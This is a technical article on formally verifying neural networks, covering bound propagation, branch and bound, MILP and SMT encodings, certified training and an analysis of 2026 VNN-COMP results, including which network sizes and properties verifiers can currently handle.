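Local robustness compares every image in a box with one fixed photograph. *Global robustness* lets both inputs vary. For a network that predicts a number, such as the remaining life of a bearing, a developer could require that

|x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for all pairs of permitted inputs x and x′. This needs no sample points, so it closes the gap between them for this one kind of failure.

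Classifiers can't guarantee that similar images always get the same label. If someone gradually blends a photograph labelled "car" into one labelled "truck", the label has to change somewhere along the way, and the images just before and after the change can be as similar as we like. The developer therefore has to exempt images on which the network is unsure, for example by requiring a stable label only where the top score leads by some margin. Someone then has to decide what the system should do with the exempt images and check how often they occur in service.

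To check global robustness, the verifier needs two copies of the network, which doubles the inputs to 10 for ACAS Xu and 6,144 for a CIFAR photograph. It also has to keep track of how the copies relate. In the absolute-value network from the first section, two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1. But a verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it can prove only that they differ by at most 1.

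Until recently, the standard file format for these problems, VNN-LIB, made such properties awkward to state. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version could describe only one network with one input and one output. Developers got around this by merging the copies of a network into one large network. Verifiers then couldn't share bounds between the copies, and the file they checked was no longer the one developers deployed.

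Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, allows several networks in one query. The developer can declare that one network is *equal to* another, meaning that both use the same model file, or *isomorphic to* it, meaning that they have the same structure but may have different weights. A verifier can then reuse what it learns about one network when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues give these uses:

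- Two equal networks can express global robustness. They can also express monotonicity, for example that more vibration never increases a bearing's predicted life, whatever the starting point.
- Two isomorphic networks can express that a network still gives nearly the same outputs around chosen inputs after retraining or *quantisation*, which stores its numbers with less precision. EASA's objective on converting a trained model raises the same question.

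Two sets of problems in the 2026 contest used these features on ACAS Xu networks. Four verifiers refuted all 50 monotonicity properties. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 properties about isomorphic networks and refuted the other four. The organizers had not yet published descriptions of either set, so it isn't clear whether anyone would need the monotonicity properties to hold. The 46 proofs are better evidence of progress than the 50 refutations because proving them requires reasoning about both networks at once, whereas a search can sometimes find a counterexample by luck.

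The new format still can't express every requirement. The verifier checks whether any input meets all the conditions in a query, so a developer can use one to prove that no input breaks a rule. But "for every obstacle, there is a steering command that avoids it" doesn't fit, because it contains a "there is" within a "for every". The developer has to supply a controller that chooses the command, as in the cersyve networks, and prove that this controller works. The format also has no trigonometric functions. A set of problems about power grids needed sines and cosines, so the networks include extra layers to calculate them. An assessor would have to review those layers, since a mistake in them changes the property.

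### Do small radii matter?

Local proofs leave out the fog, hidden signs and unexpected obstacles that cause vehicles to crash. An accident investigator might therefore object that proofs about a pixel changing by two steps or a camera moving 10 micrometres don't concern real hazards.

A proof rules out one defined failure. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary testing missed that failure near roughly 1,092 photographs. A developer worried only about random noise may still be able to rely on tests. Proofs matter more if an attacker might search for counterexamples, although the attacker might also make changes larger than two steps.

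The value of ruling out the defined failure depends on why the developer chose the radius. If the radius matches the camera's measured noise, as EASA's guidance calls for, a proof rules out noise as a cause of error around that photograph. If the developer chose 1/255 because the verifier finished quickly, the proof may not correspond to any hazard in the safety case. MetaRoom's proofs have the same weakness on a real robot, whose camera probably shakes by much more than 10 micrometres. To be useful there, the proofs would together have to cover an unbroken range at least as wide as the shaking.

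## Choosing between complete and incomplete verification

A proof from a sound incomplete verifier is as good as one from a sound complete verifier. The two kinds of verifier differ in how long they take and how many properties they leave undecided.

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

The output is 0 when x is negative, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. So the property y ≤ 0.6 is true. Let a and b be the outputs of the two units, so that y = a − b.

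### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates a range for each number in the network. If z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). For a weighted sum, the upper limit takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight:

Σ w_i z_i ≤ Σ (positive w_i) · u_i + Σ (negative w_i) · l_i

In the example, a lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives a number between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit on y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. This is above 0.6, so the property is undecided.

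As with the absolute-value network in the first section, the limit is loose because no single x gives both a = 1 and b = 0. In a deep network this error tends to grow with every layer. But interval bounds are fast, since they take little more computation than running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a unit's input z can be negative or positive, the graph of ReLU(z) lies inside a triangle with these sides:

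ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the first unit, l is −1 and u is 1, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, b is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Together these give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This bound is tighter but still above 0.6, so the property remains undecided. The triangle allows a to be 0.75 at this point, although the real unit outputs 0.5.

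To get the best bound from all the triangles in a network, a verifier has to solve a linear program, which is slow for large networks. CROWN and similar methods replace the two lower sides with one line, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. The verifier then substitutes these lines layer by layer from the output back to the input, without a solver. Every α gives a correct bound, but some bounds are tighter. In the example, α = 0 for the second unit gives a limit of 1, no better than intervals. α = 0.25, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, gives 0.875, and α = 0.5 gives 0.75, the same as the full triangle. α-CROWN searches for good slopes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that several fast verifiers differ mainly in how they choose these lines.

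### Branch and bound

Branch and bound relies on the fact that the maximum over a range is the larger of the maxima over its two parts:

max over [−1, 1] of y = the larger of (max over [−1, 0] of y) and (max over [0, 1] of y)

For x between −1 and 0, both units are off and y is 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit is on, so a equals x exactly, and the triangle for the second unit gives

y ≤ x − max(0, x − 0.5)

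This is never more than 0.5, so the verifier has proved the property with one split. It has also found the true maximum.

The same split doesn't help with interval bounds, because the limit for x between 0 and 1 is still 1. Interval bounds need at least five pieces: one from −1 to 0.6 and four more of width 0.1. Verifier developers constantly face this trade-off, since a tighter bound takes longer to calculate but leaves fewer pieces to check.

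On harder problems, the verifier keeps splitting the undecided pieces until none are left or it finds a counterexample.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would make 2^3072 pieces. For images, verifiers usually split on the network's units instead, with one branch where a unit is on and another where it is off. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, splits inputs on smaller problems and units on larger ReLU networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. β-CROWN, the other half of α,β-CROWN, builds the on/off assumptions into bound propagation, so it can bound each branch quickly on a graphics processor.

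### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

A developer can also give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In a *mixed-integer linear program*, each ReLU unit gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ M·s, a ≤ z + M·(1 − s)

where M is a constant at least as large as z can ever be in either direction. If s is 1, a has to equal z. If s is 0, a has to be 0 and z can't be positive.

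The example has two switches and so four settings:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – |

No setting allows y to exceed 0.6, so the property is true. To avoid checking every setting, solvers first let the switches take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then branch on the switches as needed.

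If M is too large, the first bound is useless when switches are fractional. With M = 1,000, for example, a can reach about 500. If the developer replaces M with the exact limits u and −l, the constraints with fractional switches reduce to the triangle, which is why some verifiers run bound propagation before they call the solver. If M is too small, the constraints rule out things the network can do, and the solver may report a false property as proved. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable limits are guaranteed to exist only if the property bounds every input.

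An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* accepts logical conditions as well as arithmetic, so a developer can write a ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then z, else 0". With n ReLUs, the solver may have to examine 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that this also happens in practice, so the approach is feasible only for very small networks.

Reluplex delays splitting by letting units temporarily have the wrong output and repairing them one at a time. Suppose it is looking for an input with y ≥ 0.6 in the example, and starts with x = 0, a = 0.6 and b = 0. The first unit is wrong, because ReLU(0) is 0, so Reluplex raises x to 0.6. Now the second unit should output 0.1. Correcting it lowers y to 0.5, so Reluplex raises a to 0.7, which makes the first unit wrong again. After a set number of repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits it into "on" and "off" cases. Katz's team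 found that many units never needed a split, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

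Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0, "not p" as 1 − p, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

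1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds these values, so for n clauses the sum can reach n exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

There is a complication, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the contradictory clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" both come out as 1. To exclude such values, the 2017 proof adds units that compute

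ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But for p = 0.5 the result is 0, which meets the requirement, so the trick fails. One repair is to require the result to equal ε, which is true only when p is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof, repaired them and confirmed the conclusion. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and offsets can take only three values, one of them zero. Simplifying the architecture therefore doesn't make verification easy in general.

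Developers should not expect a verifier to be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, because such a verifier would prove that P = NP. But this hardness result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Verifiers settle the ACAS Xu problems in at most two minutes each, despite the 2^300 possible on/off patterns of the network's ReLUs.

This is possible because many units can't change state within the region a property covers. For example, if a unit's input always lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the unit is always on, so the verifier doesn't need to relax or split it. Once every unit's state is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. If only 20 units can change state, there are at most about a million patterns to check, however large the network is. A larger perturbation radius usually lets more units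 change state, so a network that is easy to verify at a small radius can be infeasible to verify at a larger one.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights represent its function. Ladner and colleagues include a set of contest problems from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more of its units can change state. The rewritten network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

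### The convex relaxation barrier

In the example, no choice of slopes brings the bound on y below 0.75, because the triangles allow no tighter bound. Salman and colleagues showed that this kind of limit applies to every method in their framework, which relaxes each activation function separately, even if the method solves a reformulated version of the problem called the *dual*. They named this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

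To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they calculated the best possible bounds of this type for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows their results for two networks that classify small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Both networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, and the perturbation radius is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One network was trained on adversarial examples and the other to be easy to verify.

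| Share of test images | Trained on adversarial examples | Trained to be easy to verify |
|---|---|---|
| The network mislabels the original image | 3.33% | 4.09% |
| The network mislabels the image or a known neighbour | 16.25% | 14.45% |
| A mixed-integer solver found no proof within its one-hour limit | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| The best relaxation of this type found no proof | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| A fast relaxation found no proof | 71.34% | 18.32% |

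For the network trained on adversarial examples, the huge calculation improved on the fast relaxation by only about 10 percentage points. The mixed-integer solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images that the best relaxation couldn't verify. So a developer who gets "undecided" from a fast verifier on a network like this shouldn't assume that the property is false, or that more effort on the same kind of relaxation will decide it.

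The barrier doesn't apply once a verifier splits the problem, as the example showed. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past it with a better relaxation, which still treats one unit at a time but considers the separate inputs that feed it. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true output at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is 0, but the triangle uses only the sum and allows an output of 1. The output can also never exceed 1 + x₂, and adding this constraint lowers the limit at that point to 0.

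### Constraints on several units

That improvement doesn't help with y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), because each unit there has only one input. The looseness comes from treating the two units separately. A *multi-neuron constraint* links them:

3a ≤ x + 1 + 2b

This is true for every x from −1 to 1. At x = 0.5, where b can be 0, the constraint limits a to 0.5, whereas the triangle allowed 0.75. If the verifier adds this one constraint to the triangles, the limit on y drops to 0.5 and the proof succeeds without splitting.

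The constraint is also a *cutting plane*, an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but that excludes some of the impossible points the relaxation allows. This one excludes the point where x is 0.5, a is 0.75 and b is 0.

Useful constraints are hard to find. A network with 300 units has 44,850 pairs of units and about 4.5 million groups of three, so a verifier can't include constraints for all of them. Developers instead combine a selection of constraints with branch and bound, so that each branch starts from a tighter bound. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes how α,β-CROWN does this with cutting planes and the verifier MN-BaB does it with multi-neuron constraints.

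### Certified training

Developers can also change the network instead of the verifier. The function in the example can be written another way:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

This gives the same output for every x, but now the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the outer one lies between 0 and 0.5, and plain interval bounds show that y is at most 0.5. The method that needs the least computation proves the property at the first attempt because these weights make its bounds tight enough.

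*Certified training* looks for weights like these. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. In certified training, the developer also calculates bounds on the scores for every input in a box around each example. The worst case combines the lower limit on the correct label's score with the upper limits on all the others. A typical method minimises a mixture:

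(1 − κ) · (loss on the example or an adversarial version of it) + κ · (loss on the worst-case scores)

A larger κ yields more proofs but lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used a method of this type, MTL-IBP, to train the CIFAR-10 classifier described in the first section.

The right-hand column of the table above shows the benefit of certified training. The fast relaxation left 18.32% of the images without a proof, close to the 14.45% for which no proof is possible. The mixed-integer solver finished every case, so certified training helps complete verifiers too. Loose methods can work surprisingly well for training. Salman's team cites work in which careful training with interval bounds gave the best verified accuracy of its time.

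But certified training reduces accuracy. With ordinary training, the same architecture mislabelled 2.05% of the test digits. With certified training, it mislabelled 4.09% at a radius of 0.1, 15.72% at 0.2, 39.22% at 0.3 and 67.97% at 0.4. These networks are small and date from 2019, and later training methods may lose less accuracy. But a developer who needs proofs at a large radius could still end up with a network that is provably stable and often wrong. For a safety case, the developer would have to show that the extra errors cause less harm than the instability would have.

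### Combining methods

A sensible procedure is to search for counterexamples first, because the search is quick and one counterexample disproves a property. The developer can then run an incomplete verifier on the properties with no counterexample found, and use a complete verifier only on those still undecided.

Kaulen also wrote a deliberately basic contest entry, SuperSimple, which carries out only the first two steps. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. These figures probably understate what incomplete methods can do on everyday problems, because the organisers of several problem sets had removed the properties that basic CROWN could prove. Still, they suggest that the more computationally intensive methods are mainly worth using when the developer needs proofs.

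An incomplete verifier may be enough to prove robustness around each of thousands of images for a network that had certified training. If the safety case depends on a single property of a small controller, a complete verifier is the better choice because an undecided result is useless.

Running more than one complete verifier can also settle more properties. König tested five CPU-based verifiers, with their default settings, on 2,500 robustness properties of MNIST networks with ReLU units. Together they settled 1,913 of the properties, but only 42 were settled by all five. Three GPU-based verifiers together settled 2,308, of which 948 were settled by all three. Some of this variation would disappear if an expert tuned each tool, but many developers will use the default settings.

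### Verdicts that aren't proofs

Verifiers usually report a proof as "unsat", which means no input satisfies the description of a counterexample. Some tools also print "unsat" for weaker results.

NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, can prove properties but also offer *conformal* methods, which give only probabilistic guarantees. The basic idea is to run the network on random inputs and use the results to predict the next one. If a developer draws n inputs at random and puts the outputs in order, the next random input will give an output no higher than the k-th lowest with probability at least

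k/(n + 1)

With 999 samples, the chance that the next output exceeds the highest one so far is at most 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a network violates its property on 0.01% of inputs. There is a 90% chance that all 999 samples miss the violation, in which case the conformal guarantee would be correct even though the property is false. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same random distribution as the samples, so it doesn't cover adversarial inputs. Conformal results can be useful for networks that are too large for a proof, but they belong with the statistical tests in a safety case. The contest's published totals of "unsat" answers, 1,028 for NNV and 632 for n2v, don't show how many came from conformal methods.

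SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, spreads test inputs evenly over the permitted range, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and records the most extreme outputs it finds. If these don't violate the property, it can report "unsat". In the example, it would probably find a maximum of 0.5 and correctly report that y ≤ 0.6. But the highest output a search finds can be lower than the true maximum, so the search can't prove an upper limit. Bound propagation can, because the limit it computes is never below the true maximum.

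Das acknowledges this and calls the "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox has a separate search mode for problems with binary inputs and outputs, which never reports "unsat" because a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. The same reasoning applies to its main mode, which produced 204 "unsat" answers in the contest. An assessor should treat each of those answers as a test that found no failure.

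## Judging whether a network is small enough to verify

A developer who has chosen a property and a method still needs to know whether the verifier will finish. ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets no maximum network size, and the hardness result in the previous section covers only the worst case. The best public evidence on this question comes from VNN-COMP, the annual contest that supplied many of the earlier figures.

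### How the contest works

An *instance* is one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as an image classifier with 100 photographs. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits, which should total at most six hours, enough for six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, a large image classifier.

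Each team picks one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools, including the top eight, used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A company could easily rent a more powerful machine.

After awarding the points for right and wrong answers described in the first section, the organizers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it scores 100. This stops a set of 1,080 instances from outweighing a set of 12. A tool can therefore score 100 without solving every instance. α,β-CROWN did so on a set of traffic-sign classifiers after settling 36 of 45 instances, none of them by proof. The number of solved instances is more useful than the score for judging feasibility.

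The participants also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for go into the *regular track*, and those with at least one vote go into the *extended track*. Teams have little reason to vote for problems that their tools can't read, so the vote probably favours problems that current verifiers can handle. It doesn't exclude all hard problems, since the traffic-sign benchmark was in the regular track and only three tools solved any of its problems.

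### From 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP first ran in 2020, according to its website. The networks in the 2026 contest are much more varied than the original ACAS Xu family, but the largest, VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, comes from a 2022 benchmark. The benchmarks for vision transformers, traffic signs and a small object detector are labelled 2023, and the one for sentence classifiers is labelled 2024. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has shrunk from four networks in 2022 to the two medium-sized ones. Verification has become much faster. Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days, whereas α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds in 2026. The total number of solved instances is a poor measure of progress because the problems change every year, and Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed for comparisons between years.

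### Results in 2026

The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, solved 1,551, or 46%. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances.

The benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, so the 94% figure can't be taken as a verifier's chance of settling a property of a new network. Nearly a third of the regular instances come from safeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN didn't solve, 205 belong to seven benchmarks, all of them about networks that process images. It missed only four instances in the other 17 benchmarks combined.

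The table shows the best result by a single verifier on eight of the regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten safety properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 2–16 of 400–800 in the robustness properties | Robustness, monotonicity, if-then | 45 | 17 | 0 |
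| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO | Unclear | 8,112 | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
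| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Local robustness, radius 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Vibecheck achieved the TinyImageNet result, and α,β-CROWN achieved or matched all the others. The transformer row leaves out the tool ACT, which reported all 200 properties as proved, far more than any other verifier.

The contest report's overview of the networks could mislead readers in two places. It labels some of these benchmarks "extended", although the report's statistics and results place all eight in the regular track. It also lists the YOLO network as having between 1 and 308 inputs, but the network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels. The YOLO entry nearly matches another benchmark's entry, so its parameter count is probably wrong too.

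The Collins networks are the most encouraging example for aviation. They estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, as in the ForMuLA study, and seven tools settled all 62 properties. A developer with a similar network and similar properties can reasonably expect a verifier to finish.

The traffic-sign networks are the opposite case. They label between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties. The order of the results suggests that eight of the nine undecided cases have the smallest radius, 1. The networks are *binarized*, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes a way to translate such networks into logical formulas. No team in the contest describes its tool as specialized for that method, so the lack of proofs doesn't show that the method would fail.

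### Why the parameter count misleads

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties and left 77 of the 200 transformer properties undecided.

Part of the explanation is which inputs the properties allow to change. Some of the VGG-16 properties vary a single pixel. The network's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of three by three pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty. Other properties vary all 150,528 input values. A small enough radius would make even these proofs easy, but Ladner and colleagues don't state the radius in their description of the benchmark.

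α,β-CROWN found 15 of these 18 proofs in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200, so it might have left them undecided on a slightly slower computer. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the 15 easier properties.

Another reason is that many parameters can feed a small number of units. About 103 million of VGG-16's parameters are in one layer, which has only 4,096 units. The verifier needs memory and arithmetic to process these parameters, but they are fixed weights in sums, and a method that tracks linear relationships can pass through a sum without loosening its bounds. The bounds loosen at the activation functions that follow.

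Other benchmarks make the same point more starkly:

- The *TLL* networks have up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs, and many of the weights are zero. Several tools settled all 32 properties.
- The *LSNC-ReLU* network has 275 parameters and six inputs. It concerns the stability of a controller for a small quadrotor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 properties and refuted 12, but PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none.
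- The malware classifiers have up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 properties with its basic methods.

Transformers have a further difficulty. In a ReLU network, the verifier multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights. In a self-attention layer, it also has to multiply uncertain values by each other. The layer gives each pair of positions in the input a score

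s = (q · k)/√d

where q and k are lists of d numbers that both depend on the input. It then turns the scores into weights with exponentials and uses these weights to average other values, which also depend on the input.

A simpler product shows why this is hard. Suppose t lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs a straight line that is never below t². The best it can do is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 when t is 0. Over a range of width w, the best line is too high by as much as

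w²/4

If the verifier splits the range in half, the worst error falls from 1 to 1/4, and another split reduces it to 1/16, but it never reaches zero. A ReLU unit, by contrast, becomes exactly linear after a single split at zero. A verifier therefore has to split more often for a transformer, which contains thousands of these products.

The transformer results suggest that more time alone wouldn't help much. Among the first 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found most of its proofs within four seconds, although it had 100 seconds per problem. The unsolved problems probably need tighter bounds or a much better way to split.

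### How the choice of problems affects the results

Some features of the contest make verifiers look worse than they would on a developer's own network.

The transformer benchmark excludes every photograph for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a basic CROWN-like method easily found a proof. Only the difficult cases remain, so 77 undecided properties out of 200 doesn't mean that a verifier would leave 38% of ordinary photographs undecided. For example, if the attack refuted 300 of 1,000 photographs, the basic method proved 500, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the remaining 200 undecided, only 8% of the total would be undecided.

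The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out the properties that basic CROWN can prove but keep some with counterexamples. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN for its proofs, proved none of the 400 properties in these two sets. It would do better on unfiltered photographs. Kaulen's benchmark of networks with certified training also deliberately includes many hard cases.

The contest also keeps its time limits short because it has to run 13 tools on thousands of instances. A developer who needs one proof about a flight controller can let the verifier run for a week.

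Other features make verifiers look better. The teams know the benchmarks in advance and can choose different settings for each. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to the benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. It solved 78% of the instances but gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN use different algorithms, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the benefit of tuning. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future contests.

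Proposers also simplify the networks:

- The vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their developers replaced the usual *layer normalization*, which rescales values using statistics from each input, with *batch normalization*, which uses fixed statistics once training has ended. The two networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.
- The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the main part.
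- One database system used several networks, with the first choosing which of the others to run. Verifiers couldn't easily handle this choice, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace them all.

These changes are reasonable in a research contest, but a company that deploys the original architecture can't use results from the simplified one as evidence that a verifier can handle the original.

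### Current perception networks

A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million colour values, roughly 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR photograph. Many perception systems shrink the image first, but rarely to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. The networks are also larger. The standard "base" vision transformer from 2020 has about 86 million parameters and 12 layers, compared with about 70,000 parameters and at most three layers in the contest.

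The contest's closest match in image size is a set from Collins Aerospace in the extended track, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools refuted all six properties. This shows that verifiers can find failures in networks with large inputs, which is useful to a developer. It is little evidence that they can prove properties of such networks, which is much harder with so many inputs.

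Another extended set avoids the problem of large images by varying only two input values to a detector with about 100,000 parameters. Four tools settled all 39 properties, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to the other 28. A developer may be able to verify a network on large images if a few numbers can describe the change that matters, as with the blended fog images in the section on cars.

Whether a perception network is small enough to verify depends mostly on the property. A verifier may be able to prove that one described change doesn't affect a detector even when it can't prove the same for independent changes to every pixel.

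### Language models

In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converts sentences to numbers, and a small classifier takes those numbers as input. The verifier analyses only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, two outputs and 4,226 parameters in total. A supplier could not accurately describe the whole system as verified, because Sentence-BERT makes up almost all of it.

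For language models themselves, *zonotopes* are one of the main tools. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the columns of G, called *generators*, give the directions in which the points can vary. Unlike separate intervals, zonotopes record which uncertainties two values share. If x = β, a verifier with intervals finds that x − x lies between −2 and 2, but with zonotopes it finds that the difference is exactly 0.

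A verifier can propagate a zonotope exactly through a linear layer. At a nonlinear operation, it uses a linear approximation and adds an interval to cover the error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this method to language models with the verifier CORA. The paper notes that the best verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so a developer should expect many undecided results.

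*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a related method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 represents each piece of text as 768 numbers, so a full calculation would need 768² (about 590,000) generators for every attention score. The method avoids storing them by computing the bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about a second per text sample.

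The test covered five text samples, 12 attention heads and eight positions, which makes 480 queries. For one type of query in the model's second layer, with a radius of 0.001, the new method certified 47.9% (about 230 queries) and CROWN certified 0.2% (one query). Random searches found no counterexample to any certified result.

This is progress, but the queries concern attention inside the model rather than the text it produces, and GPT-2 has ten more layers after the second. VGG-16 has almost the same number of parameters as GPT-2, and a verifier can prove that its final label stays the same for 18 chosen properties. For GPT-2, more than half of the attention queries remain uncertified after two layers.

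*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also found that CROWN gives better results than plain interval bounds on small transformers but worse on GPT-2. A developer therefore can't safely choose a verification method by testing only a small version of the network.

The paper calls GPT-2 "production-scale", which is misleading in 2026. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many. The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on larger GPT models in a project called ZonoGPT, but the word "Towards" in its title suggests that the goal has not yet been reached. None of this work suggests that a supplier could soon prove a useful property of a current chatbot's full output.

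### Controllers that act repeatedly

VNN-COMP mostly involves properties of a single run of a network. But a controller runs repeatedly, and each command changes the next input. To prove that a car never gets too close to the one ahead, a verifier can start with a set of possible states, calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeat.

Any looseness then carries over into the next step. If every step makes the set 5% too wide, it is 11 times too wide after 50 steps and more than 130 times too wide after 100, which a controller acting ten times a second reaches in ten seconds. A stable controller may shrink the set again, and a verifier can split it, but a network that is easy to verify for one step may still be too hard to verify over a useful period.

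A separate contest covers these problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks in which neural networks control physical systems. Only four tools took part (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), while VNN-COMP had 13. Someone developing a controller therefore has fewer tools to choose from and fewer published results to compare with.

### Testing a sample of properties

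A developer can use the contest to judge which networks are worth trying to verify, but can only find out whether verification is feasible for a particular network by trying a verifier on it.

The developer should first choose the property and the radius, then use quick bounds to count the units that can change state. A complete verifier should easily handle 20 such units. It may also handle 100,000, but only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most branches early.

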